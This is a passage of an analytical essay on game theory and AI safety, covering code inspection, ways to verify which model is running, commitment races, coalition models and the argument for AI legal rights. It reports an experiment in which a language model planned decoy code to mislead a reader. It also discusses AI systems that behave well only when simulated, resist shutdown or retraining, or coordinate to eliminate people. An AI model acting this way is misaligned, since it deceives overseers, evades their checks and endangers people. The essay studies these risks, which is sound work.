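An even split of the 6 points from coexistence fails because A would get 3 points per round, and it could get 4 by submitting a program that eliminates B. Programs can enforce a split of 4.5 points for A and 1.5 for B. Each program keeps to this split if the other has the agreed text, and A's program eliminates B if B's text differs. A would then lose half a point per round by submitting an attacking program, and B would lose everything by submitting any program other than the agreed one. But if A could get 7 points alone, no split of the 6 points would match that.

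B can improve its terms only if it can hurt A. Suppose B's program can recognise an attacking program and destroy some of A's assets before the attack succeeds, which permanently lowers what A earns alone.

| A's lone payoff | Loss per round that B can impose | Least A will accept | Most B can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | No bargain |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

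With a loss of 1.5 points, even the equal split becomes enforceable. B can read A's code equally well in every row, so the difference comes entirely from what B can do in response.

Transparent programs are more useful when power is about to shift, because they can hold both sides to a bargain made beforehand. In the earlier example of Powell's commitment problem, the rising side could not promise a lasting share. War was worth 0.54 points per round to the declining side and 0.36 to the rising side, while peace would have left a full point to divide. If both sides handed their decisions to programs that always gave the declining side 0.6 and the rising side 0.4, each would do better than by fighting. The declining side can get these terms because it could still fight when the programs take over. Once its chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, war is worth only 0.09 to it, and even with transparent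 programs it might have to accept little more than that.

### Checking that the code is real

The theory also assumes that the code a player shows is the code it runs. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

An imperfect check can still deter a player from swapping programs. Take the earlier game where mutual waiting pays 3 points, striking alone pays 5 and mutual striking pays 1. Suppose A shows B a program that waits but runs one that strikes, and that B detects the swap with probability q and strikes too. A then expects q + 5(1 − q) points, so it does no better by cheating if q is at least 0.5. If a successful strike were worth 21 points to A, B would have to detect at least nine swaps in ten. The check deters A only if B can hurt A in time.

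There are several technical ways to check which AI model is running, and each leaves a gap:

- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It shows whether two copies of a model's weights are identical, but not which copy a server is using.
- A secure chip can sign a record of the software it has loaded, which engineers call remote attestation. The inspector then has to trust the chip's maker, and to trust that nobody with physical access has tampered with the chip.
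- A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a model with a given fingerprint without revealing the weights. For a large model, producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.
- An inspector who has no access to the hardware can send test questions and compare the answers statistically with those of the expected model. But the owner could run the promised model for the tests and another one for everything else.

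Even if one of these methods works, it identifies the model without showing what the model will do.

### Later changes and other programs

A code inspection can be correct when it is made and later go out of date. Suppose A has agreed to a lock that stops it from altering its program, and the lock has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each round. The lock then has a 63 per cent chance of failing within 100 rounds. If A's lone payoff has risen to 7 by the time the lock fails, A will eliminate B as soon as it can.

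The lock doesn't protect B if A controls it. If B controls it, B has some power over A after all, and must be able to keep that power as A becomes stronger for the lock to go on protecting it.

The program must also control every action that matters. Kovařík and his co-authors assume that a simulation captures all parts of the other agent, and they acknowledge that researchers will eventually have to drop this assumption. A program that handles A's trade with B may have no control over A's factories, weapons or copies running elsewhere. A could fully comply with an agreement through the program B inspected and attack through another.

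### Understanding what the code will do

FairBot's rule can be stated in one sentence, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input.

A neural network that reads all of its opponent's weights has to be very large, and if the opponent reads it in return, the opponent must be larger still. Another obstacle is that very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, and a layer of only ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Lin and colleagues conclude that no workable method exists for learning to recognise the same behaviour despite such differences.

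This argument concerns networks that read each other's raw weights. It does not rule out specialised tools that extract some useful information from a network, such as whether it tends to keep agreements. But knowing that tendency would not be enough for a weak player if a single broken agreement could eliminate it.

Lin and colleagues propose that AI agents act through short programs, which language models can write and read. This helps only if the program makes the decision itself. A ten-line program that passes every choice to a trained network is easy to read but reveals very little about what the agent will do.

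B could instead run A's network and watch what it does. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation works even on programs that are hard to interpret. But Kovařík and colleagues note that it relies on the simulated agent being unable to tell simulation from reality, which may be harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. A system that could tell the difference might hold off in every simulation and attack in the real interaction.

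### When only one side can read

Inspection may also work in only one direction. A powerful AI system might be able to predict people, or simpler AI systems, that cannot predict it. Kovařík et al. study games where one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's move before choosing its own. They give examples in which this helps both players, only the player who learns the move, only the other player, or neither.

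| Game | Player who reads | Player who is read |
|---|---|---|
| Lending money to a possible thief | Gains | Gains |
| Guessing a number the other has chosen | Gains | Loses |
| Replying to a move the other can commit to | Loses | Gains |
| Starting a business with a partner who might steal | Loses | Loses |

In the lending game, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI assistant manage it. If the assistant is honest, she and the company earn $25,000 each. If it is dishonest, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Without code inspection, Alice expects theft and declines.

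Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. If she always paid, the company would have no reason to steal, and she could save the fee by trusting the assistant blindly. In equilibrium, she inspects five times out of six and trusts blindly otherwise, while the company submits a dishonest assistant 7 per cent of the time. Alice's expected payoff is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000.

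If inspection costs only $2,000, Alice inspects just as often, but the rate of dishonesty falls to 2 per cent. If it costs more than $20,000, inspection isn't worth paying for. At any positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which the company is usually dishonest and Alice walks away without inspecting.

Having its code read helps the company because it wants to make a believable promise, but it harms a player whose safety depends on concealment. Suppose B hides its only means of retaliation in one of 20 places, and A can search one of them before attacking. A has a 5 per cent chance of finding it by guessing, but is certain to find it if A can read B's code. One-sided code inspection could therefore destroy the rough parity that a weak player had achieved by hiding.

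In the business example, B keeps its share of the profits behind a four-letter password. If A can easily predict the password, A will steal the money. B expects this and refuses to work with A, so both lose.

Sometimes it is the reader who loses. Suppose B chooses left or right and A replies with up or down, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
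| **A chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A cannot read B, B does better with left whatever A does, so A chooses down and gets 2 points. If A can read B without losing points, B may choose right, knowing that A will see this and choose up, which gives A only 1 point. A weak player could gain from being read in this way, but only if it has a move that makes the strong player prefer to give way.

For a player that fears elimination, the ability to read the stronger side is thus usually worth more than being readable itself. But the stronger side may be able to make its own moves partly unpredictable. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a reader who can learn only how likely each move is. In their lending game, an honest borrower earns $20,000 for each side, while a dishonest one takes $100,000 from Alice.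 Inspection then fails as follows:

1. The borrower could submit a program that is always honest, but it gains by submitting one that sometimes steals.
2. Once Alice has paid for the inspection, she will lend as long as the program is honest at least five times in six, because she then breaks even or better.
3. If the borrower goes down to that rate, Alice can never recover the cost of inspecting, so she stops doing it.
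4. Without inspection, the borrower would always steal, so she does not lend.

The outcome improves if Alice can also lend a smaller amount without the program being able to detect it. She then lends in full only if the program is honest at least 88 per cent of the time, which leaves enough profit to pay for a cheap inspection. The paper also proves that this kind of inspection never helps when the program can observe the inspecting player's move before choosing its own. People who hand control to an AI system would be in this position if the system could observe that they had done so.

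A player who can read the other's code has to tolerate more exploitation when her alternative to cooperating is poor. If refusing to lend cost Alice $40,000, she would lend to a program that stole half the time.

### Racing to commit

When players can use code to bind themselves, the first to do so may gain an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about future consequences will face this pressure generally, since they give in to credible threats and make threats they expect to work. They therefore have reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

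In the earlier example, A and B can share 6 points, or A can eliminate B and get 4 alone. If A commits to taking 5.5 before B has committed to anything, B does best to accept 0.5. If B first commits to refusing anything below 1.5, A does best to accept 4.5. But if both make these commitments without seeing the other's, their demands add up to 7, so A eliminates B and gets 4, and B gets nothing.

Each player gains 1 point by making the tougher demand if the other has not yet committed, and loses half a point if the other has. Each should therefore make the tougher demand unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to have committed already. Inspecting code does not prevent both players from making the tougher demand if the inspection comes too late.

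The players could also fight because they want to be fair. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullying, but one judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

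The two rules can differ widely. Suppose two players divide 10 points, but the first has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first player about 3.3 and the second about 6.7, which is two-thirds of the most each could get. If each player has committed to fighting for the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 11.7 points and they go to war.

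Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems might not wait even if they foresaw this, because each gains by committing before the others, although all would benefit if everyone learned more first. Even if people rarely carry out ruinous threats, he argues, AI systems might do so more readily because they could bind themselves more easily by altering their code, some would be harder to retaliate against, and they might care less about their reputations. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

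Other solutions remain tentative. A waiting period in which either side could withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's would prevent some collisions, but players might then race to decide last. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent system could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

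### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who cannot avoid incompatible demands may still be able to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a function f that turns any pair of programs p into another pair f(p). Each player's payoff from f(p) must be at least as high as from p, and for some p at least one player must get a strictly higher payoff.

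DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two main examples from work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

In simulated conflict, the players bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its result. Suppose two equal sides each insist on 60 of 100 points, and a real war would destroy 40. A real war would then be worth 30 points to each on average, while a simulated war would be worth 50.

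A player using a surrogate goal designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about what the player itself values. An opponent's best threat is then against the new thing. If the opponent carries out that threat, it does not harm what the player originally valued.

Neither method requires the players to agree on what is fair, and neither is meant to change how much each side demands. This makes them attractive to a strong player but limits how much they can help a weak one. If A is certain to win any war against B, honouring the result of a simulated war gives A everything.

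DiGiovanni describes a stronger version that leaves no player worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. When A insists on 5.5 points and B on 1.5, conceding would give A 4.5 and B 0.5, so under this version they get at least these amounts instead of 4 and 0. B survives, but only because coexistence was worth more to A than elimination. If A's lone payoff were 7, A would have no reason to take part.

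Players may refuse an improvement that would benefit them all. Each may expect the other to bargain harder if conflict becomes less harmful. They may also disagree over which improvement to use, which recreates the original bargaining problem. One remedy is for a player to accept an improvement only if the other makes the same demands it would have made had the player refused.

To check this, a player has to establish what the program would have done in a situation that never arose, as well as what it will do. The method therefore needs even better inspection than ordinary program equilibrium does. DiGiovanni lists this ability among the assumptions that need more research, along with players committing at the same time. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but that early systems or their developers might prevent this by making hasty commitments.

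### Language models that read and write programs

Language models make some of these questions testable because they can inspect code that a simple text comparison can't handle. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave twelve models 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated.

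OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It got 88 per cent correct after the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and still got 84 per cent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Other models improved greatly when told to reason step by step. GPT-4o mini rose from 49 to 80 per cent on the original code. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

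Even so, an error rate of one in eight is high if a single mistake could be fatal. The models were also worse at judging programs with random elements, which an attacker could add on purpose. The test was also easier than real inspection because the programs were not written to mislead a reader. It did not measure how a program would treat a player it could exploit or destroy.

In a second set of experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times and could rewrite their programs between meetings. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program when writing, and its own program received the opponent's current code as input. At each meeting, the programs played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a "coin game", in which two players collect coins on a small grid. Taking any coin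 earns 1 point, but taking one of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose 2.

The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponents when it helped. The agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often, according to GPT-4o, which classified the programs. But they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types.

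One deceptive agent worked out that its opponent in the coin game always followed the same simple rule, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it proposed a decoy function that looked like an ordinary simple strategy, bland names for the functions that made the prediction and chose the reply, and a comment calling the method a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

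The example shows that a model in 2025 could plan a program around misleading the next reader. The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and its prediction of the opponent's move is easy to find. Because the instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments, the example is weak evidence about how well a model could hide its intentions. It is also no evidence that models deceive without being told to.

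The programs also relied most on reading the opponent's code at the first meeting, and much less at later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit for tat. Responding to what an opponent had done was apparently easier than analysing its code, but it would not help against an opponent that could eliminate the other player with its first betrayal.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

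The most encouraging result came from a smaller test with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers told pairs of agents to write programs that cooperated with similar programs, without letting them agree on a shared text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Language models can avoid much of the fragility of exact matching, at least when both sides are told to cooperate.

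Lin and colleagues instead had two o4-mini agents take turns rewriting their programs, each in response to the other's code, with the scores and any error messages as feedback. In three simple games where both players always received the same payoff, the agents quickly reached the best possible result, such as a combined 22 points in a game with heavy penalties for mismatched choices. They did less well in a task where they had to collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell towards the end.

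Because the players' interests coincided in all four tasks, neither had any reason to deceive or attack the other. The programs also did not read each other while running, since the model had read the opponent's code beforehand. These results therefore concern coordination more than trust. No player could eliminate its opponent in either set of experiments, so neither set tested whether a language model could recognise a program written to cooperate until it could eliminate its opponent.

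## Third parties and the fear of being next

An eliminated player cannot punish its attacker, but others may be able to. They could help players with a good reputation and shun those with a bad one, which biologists and economists call indirect reciprocity. They could also join forces against a player that threatens them, which international relations scholars call balancing. Even if outsiders do nothing, an attacker that needs an ally may hold back for fear that the ally will attack it next.

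### Shunning an attacker

Axelrod excluded reliable reputations from his game, so his results do not cover indirect reciprocity. In a simple model of it, a helper gives up c points, the recipient gains b points, and the recipient never repays the helper directly. Players help anyone unless they know that the person has refused to help others. Someone who never helps keeps c points each time, but misses out on b whenever a potential helper knows their record. If the chance of that is q, helping is the better strategy when qb > c. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived this condition in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998). If the helper gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 4, helping is better only when more than one potential helper in four knows a player's record.

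Outsiders can deter elimination by shunning the attacker, because they can continue after the victim is gone. The patient attacker described earlier expects 4.2 points per round after an attack, instead of 3. If outsiders then withhold trade worth 1.2 points per round forever, the attacker never gains by attacking, however patient it is.

The outsiders must keep withholding trade. If they resume it after ten rounds, the attacker loses at most 12 points, but at w = 0.99 the attack was worth about 106 points more than peace. The outsiders must also identify the attacker, which is harder when the best witness, the victim, has been eliminated. If they identify it only one time in three, they must withhold 3.6 points per round to have the same effect on average. An attacker that can return under a new name may escape punishment altogether.

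Outsiders who shun the attacker also lose whatever they gained from trading with it, so each may leave the shunning to the others. They could shun anyone who keeps trading with the attacker, but they would then need to know much more about who has done what and to agree on what counts as an offence, perhaps through a shared law.

### Joining against a threat

Outsiders balance against a powerful player because they could be next, whether or not they care about the victim or anyone's reputation. Many scholars have expected states to do this whenever one of them becomes too strong, but the historical record is mixed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*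 also rejects the strong version of the theory, but argues that realists, who explain world politics mainly by relative power, cannot easily give up the weaker versions.

Outsiders have a reason to stand aside, because fighting weakens the winner. Suppose three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. When two of them fight, the weaker dies and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker had. Whichever two fight first, the third can then beat the survivor. An outsider may therefore prefer to let others weaken each other, but the risk of being beaten afterward also gives each gladiator a reason not to start a fight.

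*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* looks at three historical systems with three great powers, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. But when one power suddenly declined, each of the others had a strong incentive to prey on it before the other did. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that balancing protects a party while it is useful as an ally, but may not once it is collapsing.

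### Coalitions that can turn on their members

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analyse the fear of one's own allies in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). Each player in their model has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much. Any group with more than half the power of those still present can eliminate the rest at no cost, and eliminated players never return. The survivors divide a fixed resource in proportion to their power, so each player wants as few others as possible to survive with it. Players cannot make binding promises, so a group that has just eliminated its opponents may turn on its own members.

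A group is stable if no part of it is both strong enough to eliminate the rest and stable itself. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Any two players have more than half the total, so they could eliminate the third.
2. If 4 and 5 eliminate 3, then 5 has more than half the remaining power and eliminates 4.
3. Player 4 foresees this and refuses to join the attack. In any other pair, 3 refuses for the same reason.
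4. No player is strong enough to eliminate the other two alone, so all three survive.

The same rule gives very different results for other distributions of power.

| Powers | Survivors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | The weaker member of any pair would be next |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 | 8 outweighs the other two together |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | Together they outweigh 10, and they are stable without it |
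| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | No other group strong enough to win is stable |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | 13 outweighs the other three together |

In the fourth row, the others eliminate player 2, although it threatens nobody, so they can divide the resource among fewer players. Player 4 is also weak, but player 7 needs it as protection against player 10. A weak player's safety in this model depends on whether it can decide the outcome between stronger players, not on whether it is harmless.

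Gaining strength can be dangerous too. A fourth player who joins players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 will be eliminated if its power is between 5 and 12, but will eliminate all the others if its power is above 12. A newcomer can upset a stable group even when all players have nearly equal power. Stable groups then have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, so if a fourth player joins a stable group of three, someone will be eliminated.

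The peace among 3, 4 and 5 also depends on each player knowing who would be next. Suppose the resource is worth 12 points, so that they get 3, 4 and 5 points while all three survive. Suppose also that if 4 and 5 eliminate 3, they then fight each other for the whole resource with even chances of winning. Each expects 6 points, so both gain by attacking 3. Both still gain if 4's chance of winning the final fight is anywhere between 33 and 58 per cent. Doubts about relative strength may help explain why *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* finds that systems of three great powers are more warlike than those with two or with more than three.

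Binding promises would also end the peace. If players 3 and 4 could commit never to attack each other, they could eliminate 5 and raise their shares to about 5.1 and 6.9 points. The ability to commit can help two players cooperate, but here it leaves the third unprotected.

Fear of allies influences real rulers. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) count palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's own coalition among the main internal threats to dictators. They argue that these threats help explain why dictators often appoint loyal people to jobs that require competent ones.

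### The three-person duel

In the model of coalitions, the outcome of a fight is certain. In a truel, a duel between three people, shots can miss, and the weakest player sometimes has the best chance of surviving.

Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* studies a version of the three-person duel in which chance decides who shoots next and the shooter chooses the target. Suppose A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C 50 per cent, and each wants to be the only survivor. Each does best to aim at the more accurate of its two opponents, so A aims at B, while B and C aim at A.

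1. The accuracies of the two players aiming at A add up to 1.3, while the one player aiming at B has an accuracy of 1. A therefore dies first with probability 1.3/2.3, or about 57 per cent.
2. In that case C fights B, and wins with probability 0.5/1.3, or about 38 per cent.
3. If B dies first, C fights A, and wins with probability 0.5/1.5, or about 33 per cent.
4. Overall, C survives about 36 per cent of the time.

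The next table compares this with what happens if all three choose their targets at random, or if A and B agree to shoot C first.

| Player | Random targets | Aim at the best opponent | A and B shoot C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 29% | 43% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 48% |
| C | 22% | 36% | 8% |

Amengual and Toral's figures show how much C depends on their rule against pacts. A and B would both gain by agreeing to shoot C first, but each would gain more by breaking the agreement while the other kept to it. A's chance rises to 48 per cent if A shoots at B instead, and B's rises to 54 per cent if B shoots at A. A and B therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means killing C. Anything that helps them cooperate, such as being programs that can read each other's code, makes C less safe.

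Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, found that the worst shot in a three-person duel often has the best chance when everyone fires at once. In some versions, the worst shot does best by firing into the air. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives an example in which Alice hits a third of the time, Bob two-thirds of the time and Charles always, and they fire in that order. If Alice fires her first shot into the air, Bob fires at Charles, and she then gets the first shot at whichever of them survives. This gives her a 40 per cent chance of winning, compared with 31 per cent if she aims first at Charles and 26 per cent if she aims first at Bob.

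Weakness is not an advantage in itself, though. If C hit only 20 per cent of the time in the earlier truel, its chance of survival would be 18 per cent, and if it hit 1 per cent of the time, about 1 per cent. When the next shooter is chosen at random, the best shot is the most likely survivor for more combinations of accuracies than either of the others. The fighting also results from the players' goals. If each cared only about its own survival, they could all hold their fire.

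### When outsiders cannot deter an attack

Outsiders can't stop a player who is stronger than all of them together, and they may fail to stop one they could jointly defeat if it acts or grows too fast. If four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker players can defeat the strongest only if they all take part. If the strongest player eliminates the one with 3 in a surprise attack, the other two have 9 between them, and it can eliminate them as well. It would also outweigh the other three, who have 12 between them, if its power grew by 25 per cent in a round, to 12.5. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states and make a war between great powers more likely.

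A hidden attack may bring no response. If outsiders think the victim's disappearance was an accident, they have no reason to punish anyone. If they recognise it as an attack but cannot tell who was responsible, they may suspect one another and break up the alliance that would have protected them.

A boycott also does little to deter the strongest player once that player can produce for itself what it used to buy. Such a player could behave well while outsiders can still withhold 1.2 points per round, and attack once they no longer can.

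### Would rivalry between AI systems protect people?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes three possible worlds: one with a single dominant AI, one with a few AI systems competing in a "semi-stable equilibrium", and one with an enormous number of them. A single dominant AI would have no rivals to restrain it, but people might be able to rely on several AIs to keep each other in check.

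*A Dark Forest of ASIs* argues that if there were many artificial superintelligences (ASIs), one that sought to dominate would probably recognise that the others would oppose it and might destroy it. This does not require any of them to care about people. The essay also argues that ASIs would conceal themselves, because being detected could invite an attack. But hiding from each other would make it harder for them to notice a rival's growth or work out who was responsible for an attack.

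Rivals also have much less reason to respond to an attack that does not threaten them. An AI system that took control of everything would endanger all the others, but one that harmed only people might not. It might even share what it gained with them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that a balance of power would not help if AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them.

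A comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* compares people who rely on AI rivalry to a man whose nation faced European colonisers and who expected it to sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. The colonial powers fought one another, but often left their native allies out of the deals they eventually made. The comment adds that AI systems would probably manage a joint coup even if they coordinated no better than people do.

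Rivalry between stronger powers can also protect a weaker party for a long time. The Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence for decades partly by playing France and Britain off against each other. It lost most of that leverage when France gave up its North American mainland territories in 1763.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model can represent both the hope and the reply. Suppose three AI systems have powers of 8, 10 and 12, and people acting together have a power of either 3 or 1.

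| Power of people | Can the AI systems make binding promises to each other? | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | People, 8 and 10 |
| 1 | No | 8, 10 and 12 |
| 3 | Yes | 8 and 10 |

When people have a power of 3, the weakest AI needs them, because people and the weakest AI together outweigh the AI with 10. People and the two weaker AI systems can then eliminate the AI with 12 without any of them fearing being next. When people have a power of 1, they cannot protect the weakest AI from the AI with 10, so the three AI systems eliminate people and are stable on their own. To be worth keeping as an ally, people need more power than the gap of 2 between the two weaker AI systems. They could therefore be safe with less than a tenth of the total power, but only if the AI systems are closely matched and cannot make binding promises.

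Code inspection might let AI systems make such promises. The systems with 8 and 10 would then need no protection from each other, and each would get a larger share without people. People could not easily join the agreement, since nobody can inspect a person's intentions the way a program might inspect code.

This matters even if the stronger parties are not hostile. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that cats have been quite successful at getting people to feed them and give them medical care. But people also coordinate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision because they cannot take part in human cooperation. AI systems might similarly treat people well in many respects while settling the most important questions among themselves.

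One loyal AI system might not be enough either. In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen argues that an AI defending someone's home could not just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off its power or destroy its processor with a laser. To protect the home effectively, it would have to monitor and control a very large part of the world, possibly all of it. Its rivals would then have reason to treat it as a threat and join forces against it, even if its only aim was to protect the people in the house.

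## When the other player is worth more alive

People who can neither defeat a powerful AI system nor rely on its rivals may still be safe if it gains more by trading with them than by eliminating them. Trade raises R, the payoff from living side by side, and elimination would end the trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this argument most fully in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*). They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. They propose this to protect people, whether or not AI systems have any moral claim to such rights.

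### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein's model has two players: humanity, and an AI system of roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. Each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to take away the other side's power for good, so it includes people shutting the system down or retraining it to have different goals. The payoffs are as follows, with people's first:

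| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be less severe, and that each side might hold back if it were sure the other would too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

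They argue that present law makes matters worse because it treats AI systems as property. If a system's goals overlap with a company's by 40 per cent, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If the old system retaliates, much of the harm falls on other people. Threatening the system with fines or criminal penalties would add little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

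A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose people still make the system work mostly for human goals, but the law moves 1,500 points from them to the AI, so people get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

But this result is fragile. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, any transfer large enough to satisfy the AI would leave people with less than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because every point promised to the AI comes from people, who would gain by withdrawing it later.

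### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract between people and an AI not to attack each other would not work, because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract by overthrowing humanity, no independent court would remain to hear the case. If people broke it by deleting the AI, the AI would no longer exist to bring a claim.

Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein give such a trade the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 when there is no court, so each party would rather take what the other provides and give nothing back. If a court makes a party that breaks the contract pay damages, both get 2 points when only one performs. Each party then does better by performing, since it gets 3 points instead of 2 if the other performs, and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't.

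The players can now trade in every round, earning 3 points each, or end the game by attacking. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each player has 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. In a smaller version in the article's appendix, an attack is worth 10 points and each trade 4, so trading is worth more after three rounds.

These totals leave out w. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but that is true only if w is very high. At 3 points per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994, so below that no number of rounds is enough.

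| w | Total value of 3 points per round | Points per round needed to match 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 5 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 0.5 |

The threshold falls if the players make many contracts at once, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions. A thousand contracts per round, each worth 3 points, would yield more than an attack whenever w is above 0.4.

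The model also assumes that an attacker's total is 5,000 regardless of what it has already earned from trade. In the three-round version, an AI that attacks in the last round ends up with 10 points because it loses the 8 it earned earlier. If it could keep them, it would attack, because it would end up with 18 points instead of the 12 it would get by continuing to trade. Cooperation can still last if nobody knows which round will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein require, but only future trade deters an attack.

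A more serious difficulty is that the prize for winning stays at 5,000 however patient the attacker is. A fixed prize makes sense if the attacker uses up what it seizes, but land, factories and power stations keep producing. Suppose the survivor earns 5 points per round from them. Winning is then worth 5,000 points at w = 0.999 and 50,000 at w = 0.9999, while trade is worth 3,000 and 30,000. Winning is worth more at every w because the survivor's payoff per round, L, is greater than the payoff from trade, R. To show that elimination would leave the AI worse off, Salib and Goldstein therefore need to show that people are worth more to it in each round than everything it could take from them.

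### Comparative advantage

A party that is worse at every task can still be worth hiring. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in fees. The accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less by preparing them than the lawyer would.

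They apply this to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Suppose one of its chips can find primes worth 100 points to it in an hour. The AI could service a server by using the chip to control a robot for an hour, whereas a person would need ten hours. The person will do the job in exchange for a medical formula, which the chip can work out in three minutes, enough time to find primes worth 5 points. The AI therefore gains 95 points by hiring the person, even though it could do the job ten times as fast.

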